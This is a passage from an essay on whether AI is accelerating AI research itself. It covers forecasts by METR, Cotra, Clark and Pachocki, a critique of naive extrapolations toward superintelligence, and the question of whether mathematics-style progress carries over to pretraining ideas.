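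According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected acceleration by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. thezvi puts the measured pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark more cautiously gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

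Cotra, who now works at METR but was not involved in the study, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In 2020, her median forecast put AI that would transform the economy three decades away.

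An extrapolation can give such an early date by assuming that a single observed speedup will keep repeating. Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the past year. If each further two years' worth took half as long as the last, the next would take six months, then three months, then six weeks and so on, and all of them would fit into one year. Under Cunningham and colleagues' central numbers, the loop is too weak to keep accelerating without growing inputs. A company could double its pace by starting to use AI heavily and then stay at the new pace.

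Pachocki's forecast concerns new algorithms for pretraining, the part of research that matters most for Sutskever's argument. In his essay for OpenAI, he argues that full automation of AI research gets too much attention compared with AI's contribution to these algorithms. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers in deep learning have missed simple insights for years. His precedent is the sudden success of OpenAI's models on open mathematics problems. He doesn't expect work on alignment and monitoring to advance fast enough to make it safe to use all of the resulting acceleration.

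The comparison with mathematics is more encouraging about finding ideas than about testing them. A computer can check a formal proof without training a new model, but a pretraining idea needs experiments, and some good ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them at large scale. Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experimentation than mathematics does. If the avalanche comes, it could supply the kind of idea Sutskever thinks is missing, and the companies with the most compute could test that idea first.
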